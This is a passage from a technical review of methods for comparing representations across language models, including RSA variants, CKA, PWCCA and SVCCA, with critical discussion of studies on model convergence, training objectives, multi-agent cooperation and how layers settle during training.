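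Wu and Khosla used 10,000 sentences from each of two collections of web text. NW-RSA was about 0.10 with neighborhoods of 50 sentences (0.5% of the collection) and about 0.31 with neighborhoods of 2,000. Ordinary RSA was about 0.53. The gradual weights gave the same pattern. Wu and Khosla conclude that the models' representations share a broad layout but are much less similar within small neighborhoods.

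This need not contradict the finding that neighbor overlap survives calibration, because the two studies asked different questions. Gröger and colleagues asked whether agreement increases with ability, while Wu and Khosla asked whether it is higher for close or distant pairs. Two models can also agree on a sentence's ten nearest neighbors but rank the distances to them differently, which would give a high overlap and a low NW-RSA.

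Comparing 0.10 directly with 0.53 is also misleading, because selecting close pairs lowers the correlation by itself. A pair often counts as close because it is very close in one model, and it will usually be less close in the other. Suppose the distances in two models followed a two-dimensional normal distribution with a rank correlation of 0.53, with the same relationship for close pairs as for the rest. Among the pairs in the closest 0.5% for at least one model, the correlation of the ranks would be about −0.25. The gradual weights have a similar effect, because they also depend on both models' distances.

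Real distances have more structure than this, so −0.25 is not the right baseline for the web text. Wu and Khosla also show with artificial data that NW-RSA doesn't have to rise with neighborhood size. When two sets of points were arranged the same way within each group but the groups themselves were arranged differently, the score was 1.00 for the smallest neighborhoods and 0.14 overall. Still, a low score in small neighborhoods doesn't by itself show that models agree less there. A simulated baseline for each neighborhood size would make the difference easier to interpret.

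### Which changes to a sentence reduce agreement?

Wu and Khosla developed counterfactual RSA (CF-RSA) to test what two models' representations have in common, which a high RSA score alone does not show. Ordinary RSA compares the distance between sentences i and j in model A with the distance between the same two sentences in model B. CF-RSA keeps model A's distances but replaces model B's with the distance between the original sentence i and a changed version of sentence j. If the score drops, the similarity between the models depends on something the change altered.

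The experiment covered four kinds of change, with 750 pairs of sentences for each. Swapping who did what to whom, as in "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president", hardly reduced the score. Neither did changing the syntax of embedded clauses or reversing the order of two sentences. Adding or removing a negation, such as replacing "a person" with "nobody", reduced it from 0.43 to 0.18. Procrustes and linear regression gave the same ordering.

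Wu and Khosla interpret this as sensitivity to logic. However, unlike swapping roles, negation changes which words appear, so the new words might explain part of the drop. They point out that the effect was smallest in the first layer and grew through the middle layers, which makes the words alone an unlikely explanation. The models may still represent roles even though swapping them had a small effect. In a varied set of sentences, both versions of the sentence about the doctor are probably far from most of the others, so swapping the roles leaves most distances nearly the same.

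Two further experiments tested the roles of wording, word order and meaning. In the first, one model received the original sentences and the other changed versions of them. In the second, both models received the same unusual input, including sentences and lists in which made-up words replaced the content words.

| First model's input | Second model's input | RSA |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | Same sentence | 0.47 |
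| Sentence | Paraphrase | 0.44 |
| Sentence | Same words in random order | 0.22 |
| Sentence | Shuffled list of its content words | 0.21 |
| Shuffled list of content words | Same list | 0.38 |
| Sentence with made-up content words | Same sentence | 0.34 |
| Shuffled list of made-up words | Same list | 0.31 |

The first four rows and the last three come from different sets of sentences, so small differences between the two groups mean little. Paraphrasing changed many words but hardly affected the score, while scrambling the original words cut the score by more than half. This is good evidence that agreement in late layers depends on more than vocabulary. In the first layer, scrambled sentences scored almost as high as the originals and higher than paraphrases, so early layers seem to reflect mainly which words are present.

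The RSA score of 0.31 for lists of made-up words is harder to explain by meaning. Natural sentences scored higher than any of the unusual inputs, but much of the agreement remained when the inputs had no real content words or sentence structure. Similar spellings, token counts and list lengths could contribute. A moderate RSA score between two language models therefore doesn't show that they understand sentences in the same way.

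### Do similar models solve problems in the same way?

*Convergence Without Understanding* compares representations with correct and incorrect answers. Its main experiments use 14 instruction-tuned models from eight families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered 800 problems, 200 each on mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. A problem counts as hard if at most four models solved it and as easy if at least ten did.

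Linear CKA between models averaged 0.897 on the 201 hard problems and 0.830 on the 224 easy ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect if models converge because they represent reality correctly, since they should then be most similar on problems they can solve. Similarity was higher on hard problems by 0.110 for science, 0.084 for misconceptions and only 0.007 for everyday situations. In mathematics, it was lower on hard problems (0.76) than on easy ones (0.89). The study suggests that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed must work similarly, but it did not test this explanation.

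These scores are hard to interpret because of the bias in plain CKA described earlier. Two unrelated layers of 4,096 neurons with evenly spread variance would score about 0.95 on samples of this size, higher than either group's score. Differences in how the variance is spread could therefore produce a gap of 0.067. The overlap between each problem's five nearest neighbors is more reliable, since chance would give only 2% to 3%. It was 64.5% for hard problems and 58.4% for easy ones, so the overall pattern probably isn't just due to the bias.

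The study also reports a CKA of 0.951 when two models gave different answers and 0.906 when they gave the same one. This comparison is weaker because the number of problems differs between the two conditions, and a smaller sample raises plain CKA. The study suggests attention as a possible mechanism, since it was more spread out on harder problems in all six models examined. Spread-out attention could make the models' representations more alike by averaging over the whole prompt, but the evidence is only a correlation.

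Another experiment splits each model's layers at the point where a probing classifier first predicts better than chance whether the model will answer correctly. CKA between models averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The study concludes that models read problems similarly but produce answers differently. However, its layer-by-layer comparison gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with the average of 0.274 after the split.

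*Ventriloquist LLMs* tested compatibility differently, by fitting a linear map from one model's activations to another's and passing the mapped activations to the second model's output layer, which turns them into next-token predictions. This worked almost exclusively in the last one or two layers. Two late layers could pass this test and still have a low CKA, because a linear map can stretch low-variance directions and shrink high-variance ones, while linear CKA depends mainly on the high-variance ones.

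The test also shows that transfer between two models can work better in one direction than the other, which CKA cannot capture because it gives the same score in both directions. On 100 multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-7B answered 70% correctly and Llama3-8B answered 58%. Passing Qwen's activations through Llama's output layer gave 68%, while passing Llama's through Qwen's gave 48%. Across 34 pairs of models, the quality of the generated text correlated strongly (0.898) with how similarly the models split text into tokens. Pairs whose first model had fewer than 4 billion parameters did poorly regardless.

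### Do similar models work well together?

In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) tested whether representations predict how models interact. They used 23 models from eight families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, which gave 276 pairs, including each model paired with itself. They ran the models on ordinary text, mathematics problems and questions about misconceptions. For each pair, they averaged linear CKA over every combination of layers.

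The CKA scores on Wikipedia text ranged from 0.106 to 0.92. Models from the same family were usually more similar, as they had been in 2020, but the lowest score was between two sizes of Gemma 3.

Each pair played four games that reward cooperation. In one, a model gave a one-word hint and the other had to guess the secret word. In the others, the models contributed to a shared pot of money, made demands on a dollar that they lost if they asked for too much, and tried to guess two-thirds of the average of their own numbers. Potter and colleagues then fitted a regression:

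outcome = α + β · CKA + uᵢ + vⱼ + error

The terms uᵢ and vⱼ account for each model's general tendency to do well or badly, so β measures the association between similarity and the pair's results. An increase in CKA from 0 to 1 corresponded to 88% more correct guesses, 35% more money in the shared-pot game, 30% more in the dollar game and a 4.5% higher score in the number game. The observed range of CKA was narrower, and the predicted difference in correct guesses between the least and most similar pairs was 66%.

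In four creative tasks, including stories and haiku, paired models exchanged ideas and then each wrote its own answer. Potter and colleagues grouped ten answers by content and counted the groups. Pairs with more similar representations produced fewer distinct answers, most clearly for haiku, where the number fell by 3.4 as CKA rose from 0 to 1. Answer quality showed no clear trend with CKA.

The association held with debiased CKA, different texts or the best-matching layers, so it doesn't depend on one way of calculating similarity. It also held after controlling for differences in general ability. In the number game, however, similarity no longer had a significant effect after controlling for how close the models' choices were.

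The analysis also controlled for whether the two models were identical, came from the same family, had the same tokenizer or differed in size. Similarity was still the strongest predictor of cooperation, but going from the least to the most similar pair raised cooperation by only 0.06 standard deviations. The effect may look smaller than it is, because differences between the games may inflate the standard deviation.

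Similarity in the first third of the layers had the strongest association with both cooperation and originality. Potter and colleagues suggest that models may cooperate better when they represent words and basic meanings similarly. The evidence is observational, so overlapping training data could explain both the similarity and the cooperation. A more direct test would be to change one model's early representations and have it play the same partners again.

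## Comparing training objectives

A training objective defines what a model must predict during training. The resemblance between GPT and the Transformer version of ELMo suggested that objectives affect representations, but those models also differed in design and training data. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) removed most of these differences by training the same Transformer on three objectives.

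### Three objectives, one architecture

- **Next-word prediction:** Each token's vector has to predict the token that follows. In "the cat sat on the mat", the vector for "sat" has to predict "on", and only "the", "cat" and "sat" can influence it.
- **Masked-word prediction:** The training procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random. It replaces 80% of these with a mask marker and 10% with a random token, and leaves 10% unchanged. The model sees the whole sentence and has to recover the original tokens.
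- **Translation:** An encoder reads the whole English sentence, and a decoder uses the encoder's vectors to write the translation. Voita and colleagues analyzed only the encoder, whose vectors don't have to predict a word directly.

Voita and colleagues kept the data, architecture and starting weights the same across training objectives, because differences in any of these could also lower the similarity scores between models. For example, if a next-word model had trained on news and a masked model on novels, a low score could reflect the text rather than the objective. Each model had six layers of 512 neurons. The main results come from 5.8 million English–German sentence pairs released for WMT, an annual machine translation competition, and the two language models used only the English side. The findings also held for English–French data, for training sets of 2.5 to 38 million pairs, and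 for other starting weights.

The training conditions were not perfectly matched. The masked model was trained for a million steps, and the other two were trained until they converged. Only the translation model was also trained on the German sentences.

### Objectives matter more than random seeds

Voita and colleagues ran all the models on 5,000 sentences and compared them layer by layer with PWCCA. The sentences contained more than 100,000 tokens, or about 200 for each neuron, so accidental correlations should have had little effect.

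The representations of models trained with different objectives differed far more than those of models trained with the same objective and different random seeds. This was true even though the models with different objectives had the same starting weights and the models in the seed comparison did not. A different choice of coordinates wouldn't explain the gap, since invertible linear transformations don't change canonical correlations.

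The translation and masked models were closer to each other than either was to the next-word model. Voita and colleagues suggest two reasons. The translation and masked models can use the whole sentence, while the next-word model can use only earlier tokens. The first two models also have to represent the current token to translate or recover it, while the next-word model has to represent the next one. The experiment can't separate these explanations because both differences always occur together. Comparing only the last token of each sentence would be a partial test, since the next-word model also has access to the whole sentence at that point.

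### How much each layer changes the representation

The PWCCA distance between consecutive layers fell steadily from bottom to top in the translation encoder, but not in the two language models. Voita and colleagues suggest this is because the language models gather context in their earlier layers and turn it into a prediction in later ones, which requires discarding information that the prediction doesn't need. The translation encoder leaves prediction to the decoder, so it can keep refining its representations.

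### Which tokens change and which influence others

In the same study, Voita and colleagues break these results down by token. They compute the PWCCA distance between a group of tokens' representations in two adjacent layers to measure how much the group changes. They measure a token's influence by preventing the other tokens from attending to it at one layer and computing how far those tokens' representations move from their usual values.

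| Model | Which tokens change more | Influence of rare tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word | Frequent ones, but the difference fades toward the top | Very high in every layer |
| Masked | Depends on the layer; rare ones when the model recovers token identity | Not the highest in the lower layers |
| Translation | Frequent ones in every layer | Very high in the first layer |

Rare tokens were generally more influential than frequent ones, except in the lower layers of the masked model. Voita and colleagues suspected that the exception arose because the masked model's training input contains masked and random tokens, which makes it risky to rely on any one token before taking the context into account. To test this explanation, they trained new next-word and translation models on input in which each token had a 10% chance of being replaced with a random one. The extreme influence of rare tokens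 disappeared. The experiment is good evidence for the explanation because it changes the suspected cause directly. It also suggests that the extreme influence was partly due to overfitting.

The results by part of speech were similar. Prepositions, conjunctions and other classes of frequent words changed more and influenced other tokens less. But these words are both frequent and grammatical, so the analysis doesn't show which property explains the results. Comparing grammatical and content words of equal frequency would help separate the two.

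The makeup of each group may also explain part of the frequency effect. All occurrences of "the" start with the same word embedding, and centering removes what they have in common, so at first they differ only in position. Almost all their later variation comes from context, which makes the group appear to change a lot. A group of many different rare words starts with large differences between its words. If those differences persist, PWCCA will measure less change, even if each token's representation gains just as much information from context.

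*The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues, 2026) studied parts of speech in newer models with a different method, measuring how well a token's nearest neighbors in one layer predict its neighbors in another. The study used 539 documents from the Pile. In the next-word models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, determiners, pronouns and prepositions moved furthest from their original neighbors in the middle layers, which fits the 2019 result that frequent words change more. In two encoders, ModernBERT and BigBird, the same words kept more of their original neighbors than other words did.

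Vallisa and colleagues argue that an encoder can link "the" to its noun immediately, while a next-word model has to process the noun first. However, a next-word model never updates the vector for "the" with a noun that comes later. The change seems more likely to come from the need to predict that noun. The models also differ in size and training data, so the objective may not explain the whole contrast.

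### Forgetting the input and building the prediction

Voita and colleagues use these results to explain how each objective shapes a token's representation. In the next-word model, information about the current token and its past fades as information about the next token builds up. In the masked model, the representation first gains context and loses some information about the token's identity, then recovers it near the top. The translation encoder adds context but keeps most of the information about the token.

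PWCCA supports only part of this account, because it doesn't measure what information the representations gain or lose. A large change near the top of the masked language model could come from rebuilding token identity or from something else.

The evidence about token identity comes mainly from estimates of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Voita and colleagues collected 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens and sorted their vectors at each layer into 10,000 clusters. They then estimated

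I(T; C) = Σ p(t, c) log₂ [ p(t, c) / (p(t) p(c)) ]

where t is the token, c is its cluster and the sum runs over all combinations. Suppose there were only two equally common words and two clusters. If each cluster contained only one of the words, the mutual information would be 1 bit. If each contained a 90–10 mix, it would be about 0.53 bits, and with a 50–50 mix it would be 0.

Mutual information with the input token fell from layer to layer in the next-word model and fell less sharply in the translation encoder. In the masked model it fell and then recovered in the top two layers. For the two language models, Voita and colleagues also estimated mutual information with the target token, the one the model has to predict. In the masked model they used positions where a random token had replaced the original, so that the input and target tokens differed. Information about the input token fell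 in both models while information about the target token rose.

A single token's vector can regain lost information from the tokens around it, although a layer as a whole can't contain information about the input that the layer below has lost.

These estimates don't prove that the middle layers lose a token's identity. High-variance directions dominate the distances used for clustering. If a layer stored identity in low-variance directions, the clusters would mix different words that a probing classifier might still tell apart. Voita and colleagues found nearly the same curves by checking how often a vector's nearest neighbors came from the same word, but that check also depends on distances and has the same limitation.

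They also used the nearest-neighbor method to study context. In the next-word model, the previous word became less important in higher layers, while information about the following word increased. In the masked model, the importance of neighboring words peaked at the second layer. These results fit the account well, but they don't come from PWCCA either.

*What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* provides a more direct test for speech models, using canonical correlation to compare every layer with the model's input. Among models with the same kind of objective, similarity to the input changed across layers in a similar way, regardless of model size or training data. Some models that learned to recover parts of their input became more similar to it again toward the top layers. In an untrained model, representations changed little between layers. These results agree with the 2019 account, although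 speech models may not behave like text models.

Later evidence from text gives more support to the turn toward the next token in next-word models than to the rebuilding of token identity in masked models. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (2026) decoded the intermediate layers of next-word models into tokens and described a transition from the current token to the next one, with middle layers that match neither. Wang, Ding and Zou (2025), in *Rethinking the Understanding Ability across LLMs through Mutual Information*, trained linear decoders to recover the input tokens. In next-word models, recovery improved at first and then fell in late layers. In RoBERTa-large, a masked model, it declined gradually, with no rebound in the top layers. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) also found that word identity was easiest to read with a linear classifier in the early layers of 25 Transformers.

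### Next-word and masked training on the same data

Masked pretraining gave better results on language tasks. Voita and colleagues thought this might be because a next-word model discards information about the current token and the tokens before it, and has no access to later ones. But *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025), which compared models of equal architecture and size, found that next-word training followed by masked training produced better text representations than masked training alone.

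Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, studied how temporarily switching to next-word prediction changes an encoder's representations. They trained one copy of a 22-layer French ModernBERT on 10 billion tokens of biomedical text with next-word prediction, and another on the same text with masked-word prediction. They then trained both copies for a shorter period with masked-word prediction. The experiment therefore measures the effects of next-word training that remain after this final phase, not the full difference between the two objectives.

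They compared the copies using linear CKA on 500 medical texts, with one averaged vector per text. The average divergence, 1 − CKA, was 56.5%. Two masked models with different random seeds diverged by 49.7%, so the objective added much less to the overall difference than it had in 2019. The difference was concentrated in the lower layers. For each layer, Touchent and de la Clergerie calculated

r = (1 − CKA between objectives) / (1 − CKA between seeds)

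The ratio was between 5 and 44 in layers 0 to 7, and close to 1 in the middle and upper layers. It was therefore clear only in the lower layers that objectives matter more than seeds.

The objective may affect the upper layers even if the ratio there is near 1. Divergence can't exceed 1, so if two seeds diverge by 0.7, the ratio can't exceed 1.43. In a lower layer where seeds diverge by only 0.01, a divergence of 0.2 between objectives gives a ratio of 20. The small sample also biases plain CKA upward, which could hide differences in the upper layers. On 500 texts, plain CKA would be about 0.6 for unrelated layers of 768 neurons with evenly spread variance.

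A further experiment supports the importance of the lower layers. Touchent and de la Clergerie froze the weights of layers 0 to 7 during the next-word phase. The average score on eight French medical tasks fell from 61.6 to 59.3, close to the 58.9 of the model that used masked training throughout. Freezing layers 8 to 14 instead gave 61.2. The layers identified with CKA therefore mattered for performance, at least in this model.

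*Seq vs Seq* (2025) provides a good basis for a larger test. It includes five pairs of models, with sizes from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. Each pair consists of an encoder and a next-word model matched in data, architecture and training recipe. The paper compares the models' task performance but doesn't measure the similarity between their representations.

Comparisons between models that aren't matched on data and design give weaker evidence. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* reports middle-layer CKA of 0.16 to 0.42 between three next-word models, but only 0.01 to 0.11 between them and FLAN-T5's encoder, which uses context from both sides of a token. Nearest-neighbor overlap didn't show the same separation, with values of 0.19 to 0.43 between the next-word models and 0.10 to 0.40 between them and FLAN-T5. With so few models,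 differences in data or design could also explain the CKA result.

### Diffusion language models

Masked diffusion language models extend masked-word prediction to generating text. They are trained to fill in missing tokens, whether a few or nearly all are missing. To generate text, they start with masked positions and fill them in over several steps.

*A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli et al., 2026) compares three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. LLaDA was trained by diffusion from the start, Qwen2.5 was trained by next-word prediction, and Dream started from Qwen2.5's weights and was then trained by diffusion. The paper reports the cosine similarity between each token's vectors in consecutive layers. In LLaDA, this similarity stayed above 0.95 through roughly the first 13 layers and then fell. Qwen2.5 had no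 such plateau, and Dream's pattern was close to Qwen2.5's despite its diffusion training.

Dream's layer pattern reflects its earlier training more than its latest objective, so starting weights matter in these comparisons. LLaDA and Qwen2.5 differ in starting weights, data and design, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of diffusion. Cosine similarity involves no centering, so a large shared offset can keep it high. When Goel and colleagues removed four layers, LLaDA kept 94% of its accuracy on grade-school math problems and Qwen2.5 kept 42%. Two versions of Dream kept 68% and 18%, so starting from the same weights did not make them equally robust to layer removal.

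Most CKA studies of diffusion models compare representations within a single model. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that LLaDA's representations change smoothly from layer to layer under both linear CKA and cosine similarity. *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* (2026) found a clear boundary between layers 5 and 6 of another masked diffusion model at every examined stage of filling in the text. Neither result shows how the representations would differ if the same model had been trained to predict the next word.

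Peng, Fox and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Retrain—Align* that much of what a model learns about language doesn't depend on the order in which it generates words. They converted Qwen3 models from next-word prediction to diffusion while penalizing any difference in direction between the old and new vectors at each layer. After the same number of training steps, the 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 40.5% of programming problems within ten attempts with this penalty and 31.1% without it. A diffusion model can therefore make good use of representations learned through next-word prediction. But the penalty forces the representations to stay similar, so the experiment doesn't show that diffusion training would produce them on its own.

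## Following a language model through training

To see how a model's representations develop during training, researchers use checkpoints, which are copies of its weights saved at different points. They compare each layer at every checkpoint with the same layer in the final model to find out when its representation becomes close to the final one.

### Comparing each checkpoint with the final model

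1. Save checkpoints throughout training, including one from before the first weight update.
2. Run every checkpoint on the same text and record the activation matrix Xₗ(t) for each layer l and training step t.
3. Compute s(Xₗ(t), Xₗ(T)), where T is the last step, and plot one curve per layer.
4. Train the same model from a second random seed and plot s(Xₗ(t), Yₗ(T)), where Yₗ(T) is the second model's final activation matrix for that layer.

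Each checkpoint has to process the same text so that the rows of the activation matrices match. *Pico* (Diehl Martinez, Africa and colleagues, 2025) provides an open toolkit that saves a model's activations during training and computes CKA and PWCCA between checkpoints. The toolkit normally records activations for the current training batch, which keeps changing, so comparing checkpoints requires its fixed-batch option.

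Every curve from step 3 must end at 1, because its last point compares a layer with itself. It will usually flatten before then, because most training schedules gradually reduce the learning rate, which controls the size of the weight updates. The curves are therefore informative mainly for showing whether some layers approach 1 sooner than others.

Layers' starting scores also matter when comparing how quickly they settle. Suppose layer 1 scores 0.50 before training and layer 10 scores 0.10, and a fifth of the way through training they score 0.80 and 0.64. Both layers have covered 60% of the distance from their starting score to 1, although layer 1 looks more settled because its score is higher.

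The second-seed curve helps show how much of the change is specific to one run. If a layer's similarity to its own final state rises from 0.6 to 1 while its similarity to the other model's final state stays at 0.5, the layer is probably moving toward a final representation that other runs don't share.

Some models have no obvious training endpoint. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) examines a 16-layer model from the Allen Institute for AI, whose developers made the final version by averaging models from three phases of late training. The final model is therefore not the last step of any phase. The paper also compares checkpoints with the untrained model, and reports a general trend but inconsistent results from one checkpoint to the next.

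### Lower layers first

Raghu and colleagues used SVCCA to compare the layers of two image networks during training with their final states. Layers closer to the input converged first, except at the very top of the network. A stacked LSTM trained on the Penn Treebank showed a similar pattern.

Morcos and colleagues found the same order with PWCCA in shallow LSTMs trained on the Penn Treebank and WikiText-2, as well as in the deeper LSTM described earlier. Cosine and straight-line distances also showed lower layers settling first, but less clearly.

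This order could appear even if lower layers don't learn faster, because a layer's activations depend on all the weights below it. Changes in layer 1 can keep layer 2's activations changing after layer 2's own weights have stopped. Comparing weights avoids this problem. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that a Transformer's first-layer attention weights approached their final values sooner than those of later layers. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025), which tracks the weights of a three-layer Transformer, the token embeddings became usable first, and the deeper layers then changed more rapidly.

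Researchers disagree about why shallow layers often converge faster than deeper ones. *Rethinking Neural Network Learning Rates* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that this happens because the training loss varies more smoothly with the shallow layers' weights. But *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) points out that shallow layers may stop changing either because they have reached a good state or because the gradients used to update their weights no longer reach them.

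### Freeze training

If lower layers finish early, further updates to them are of little use. Raghu and colleagues proposed freeze training, which stops updating the layers one by one from the bottom up. In their convolutional network, layer l of L stopped after a fraction l/L of the training time. With ten layers, layer 3 would stop 30% of the way through, and the average layer would train for 55% of the time. If all layers needed the same amount of computation, this would save 45% of the work of computing gradients and updates.

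Freezing also appeared to improve accuracy on new images, averaged over ten runs. The freezing schedule depended on each layer's number rather than its SVCCA score, so the experiment doesn't show that a high score identifies the right moment to freeze a layer. If a layer has stopped changing only because gradients no longer reach it, freezing it could leave it permanently undertrained.

Morcos and colleagues left open whether layer freezing would work for recurrent networks. Later methods choose when to freeze layers as training proceeds. *Rethinking the Potential of Layer Freezing for Efficient DNN Training* (2025) describes two: Egeria, which monitors each layer's progress, and SmartFRZ, which uses an attention mechanism to pick layers. The layers of large models are spread over many machines, so freezing can leave some machines with much less work than others (*Balanced and Elastic End-to-end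 Training of Dynamic LLMs*, 2025).

*GradES* (2025) applies the idea to individual weight matrices when tuning language models, freezing each one once its gradients fall below a threshold. In models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, it had frozen most matrices by step 1,400, about 40% of the way through training. In a model with 0.6 billion parameters, it froze none until step 1,600. The threshold differed between models, so this is only weak evidence that larger models settle sooner.

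### Part of speech before topic

Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, studied when a language model learns different kinds of linguistic information. They trained an LSTM with two recurrent layers to predict the next word in 227 million tokens of English Wikipedia. Training ran for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, and they recorded the model's activations after each one.

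They also trained separate LSTM taggers, each with one recurrent layer, to predict a label for the next word instead of the word itself. After "these cats", for example, a part-of-speech tagger might predict a verb. Semantic tags make finer distinctions of meaning, such as whether a comma stands for "and" or "or". The topic tagger predicted which of 100 Wikipedia articles the text came from.

| Tagger | Number of labels | Training text | Accuracy | Accuracy with shuffled labels |
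|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, coarse | 17 | Wikipedia | 50% | 21% |
| Part of speech, fine | 36 | Groningen Meaning Bank | 51% | 14% |
| Semantic, coarse | 14 | Groningen Meaning Bank | 55% | 22% |
| Semantic, fine | 67 | Groningen Meaning Bank | 50% | 17% |
| Topic | 100 | Wikipedia | 36% | 5% |

Saphra and Lopez ran all the models on the same 191,000 tokens. They used SVCCA with a 99% variance cutoff to compare the language model at each epoch with the finished taggers, matching embedding layers with embedding layers and recurrent layers with recurrent layers. This matching was reasonable because the language model's layers resembled the same layers of a model trained with a second random seed more than they resembled the other layers of their own model.

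The second-seed model also provided the ceiling of about 0.64, which Saphra and Lopez did not expect any tagger to exceed. Taggers trained on shuffled labels provided a floor for each task. Their scores were above zero, probably because the structure of the input text shaped their representations even with random labels.

In the recurrent layers, the language model was most similar to the coarse part-of-speech tagger. Similarity to the semantic taggers was lower, and similarity to the topic tagger was lowest and took longest to level off. Saphra and Lopez concluded that the model learns part of speech early and continues to learn about topic later. Part of speech depends mostly on nearby words and quickly helps with prediction, while topic requires information from further back in the text.

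The topic score was also consistently below its floor, because the language model resembled the real topic tagger less than it resembled a tagger trained on shuffled topics. Saphra and Lopez took this to mean that early in training the model had discarded the context needed to identify a topic. The score rose later, possibly because the model became better at remembering content words.

The embedding layers of the language model and the taggers became less similar during training, and the first recurrent layer's similarity to all the taggers fell before recovering. Saphra and Lopez suggest that the networks first learn simple properties of words that are useful for any language task, and that the language model then replaces them with more specialized ones.

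The first recurrent layer approached its final state slightly after the second, whereas lower layers settled first in the five-layer LSTM studied by Raghu and colleagues. Saphra and Lopez attribute the difference to their much larger training set, which gave the model enough data in the early epochs. One epoch contained more than 200 times as many tokens as the Penn Treebank's training set, so a phase in which the lower layer settled faster could have ended before their first measurement. Measuring checkpoints from within the first epoch could test this explanation. The models' different numbers of layers might also matter.

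### Is a tagger better than a probing classifier?

Saphra and Lopez also trained probing classifiers on the language model's activations. The classifiers' results stayed fairly stable across epochs, although the model's predictions improved and its representations changed. Saphra and Lopez concluded that probing classifiers are ineffective for studying how a model learns. With enough labeled examples, a classifier can memorize the most common tag for each word, so it may do well even on random embeddings.

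Comparing the model with an independently trained tagger avoids fitting a classifier to the model's activations. It also takes less computation, because the same tagger works for every checkpoint, while probing requires a new classifier for each layer and epoch. The SVCCA experiments took hours, compared with days for probing.

Later evidence doesn't support a general case against probing. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) used probing classifiers on Transformers of several sizes and found that the classifiers' scores rose rapidly between training steps 1,000 and 10,000. These classifiers were linear and had a penalty on complexity, while Saphra and Lopez used nonlinear ones. The models and training data also differed, so classifier design may not be the only reason for the different results.

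Similarity to a tagger is also only indirect evidence that a model encodes the tags. The tagger's representation contains other information about the text, which can raise the score. A language model could also encode topic in a few directions with little effect on the SVCCA average. If topic occupied 5 of 100 retained directions, perfect agreement on those five would add only 0.05 to the score.

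This makes the low topic score hard to interpret. A topic tagger can ignore the details of word order that a language model needs to predict the next word. A tagger trained on shuffled topics may keep more of these details because it never learns which information is useful. The real tagger could therefore score lower because it discarded these details, even if the language model encodes topic.

The high part-of-speech score depends on how Saphra and Lopez set up the task. When they trained the taggers to label the current word instead of the next one, similarity to the coarse part-of-speech tagger fell sharply, and the fine-grained tagger scored highest. The training text could also affect the scores, because the coarse part-of-speech and topic taggers used articles from the language model's own training data, while the semantic taggers used another collection. Comparing part of speech with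 topic is therefore fairer than comparing it with semantic tags.

Neither method shows whether the language model uses the information. Changing the relevant directions and checking whether its predictions change would address that question.

### Do Transformers settle from the bottom up?

The Pythia models suit this kind of study because each has 154 checkpoints: one from before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. *Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024) used a selection of these checkpoints to compare five models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The paper computed linear CKA between each checkpoint and the final one, using activations from the last training batch. These activations were what each attention and feed-forward layer adds to the residual stream, rather than the residual stream itself.

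Lower layers settled first at every model size. Larger models also settled sooner and more steadily. After 20% of training, the average CKA with the final state was 0.8 for feed-forward steps and 0.7 for attention in the largest model, but around 0.5 in the two smallest. The difference came from the upper layers, because more of them settled early in the larger models.

Diehl Martinez and colleagues related this to how evenly each layer's weights use the available dimensions. They measured this with the proportional effective rank:

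PER = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ) / H

Here pₖ is the k-th singular value of the weight matrix divided by the sum of all its singular values, and H is the matrix's input dimension. With four equal singular values and H = 4, the PER is 1. If one value makes up 97% of the total and the others 1% each, the PER is about 0.3.

Layers with a high PER tended to settle early. For attention weights, the correlation between the two properties ranged from 0.73 in the largest model to 1.00 in the smallest, but the smallest model has only six layers. For feed-forward weights, the correlation was much weaker, at 0.11 in the largest model and 0.63 in the smallest. As Diehl Martinez and colleagues acknowledge, these correlations don't show that raising the rank would make layers settle sooner.

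The effect of size is also hard to separate from other differences. The largest model's peak learning rate was about a sixth of the smallest model's, which could have kept the largest model's later checkpoints closer together. Small Pythia models get worse at some tasks late in training, so an early checkpoint may differ from the final one partly because the final model has deteriorated. Bias from the models' different widths should be negligible, because a full batch contains about 2 million tokens.

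Two other studies of Pythia also found that early layers settle first, using different measures. Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, built a dictionary of example activations for each layer, adding an activation whenever those already in the dictionary reconstructed it poorly. They measured the overlap between the examples selected at each checkpoint and those selected at the end of training. In models with 70 to 410 million parameters, the first two layers reached an overlap of about 1 during the last third of training. No other layer reached that level before the end, and at the second-to-last checkpoint the overlap was lower in each successive layer.

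*Layer by Layer* (2025) measured properties of each layer's representations, such as how compressed they are, instead of comparing them with the final state. The earliest layers changed little after the initial phase of training, and the middle layers changed most. Lower layers therefore tend to settle first in Pythia, but each study measures settling differently. A layer can reach a CKA of 0.8 after a fifth of training while its dictionary keeps changing until the end.

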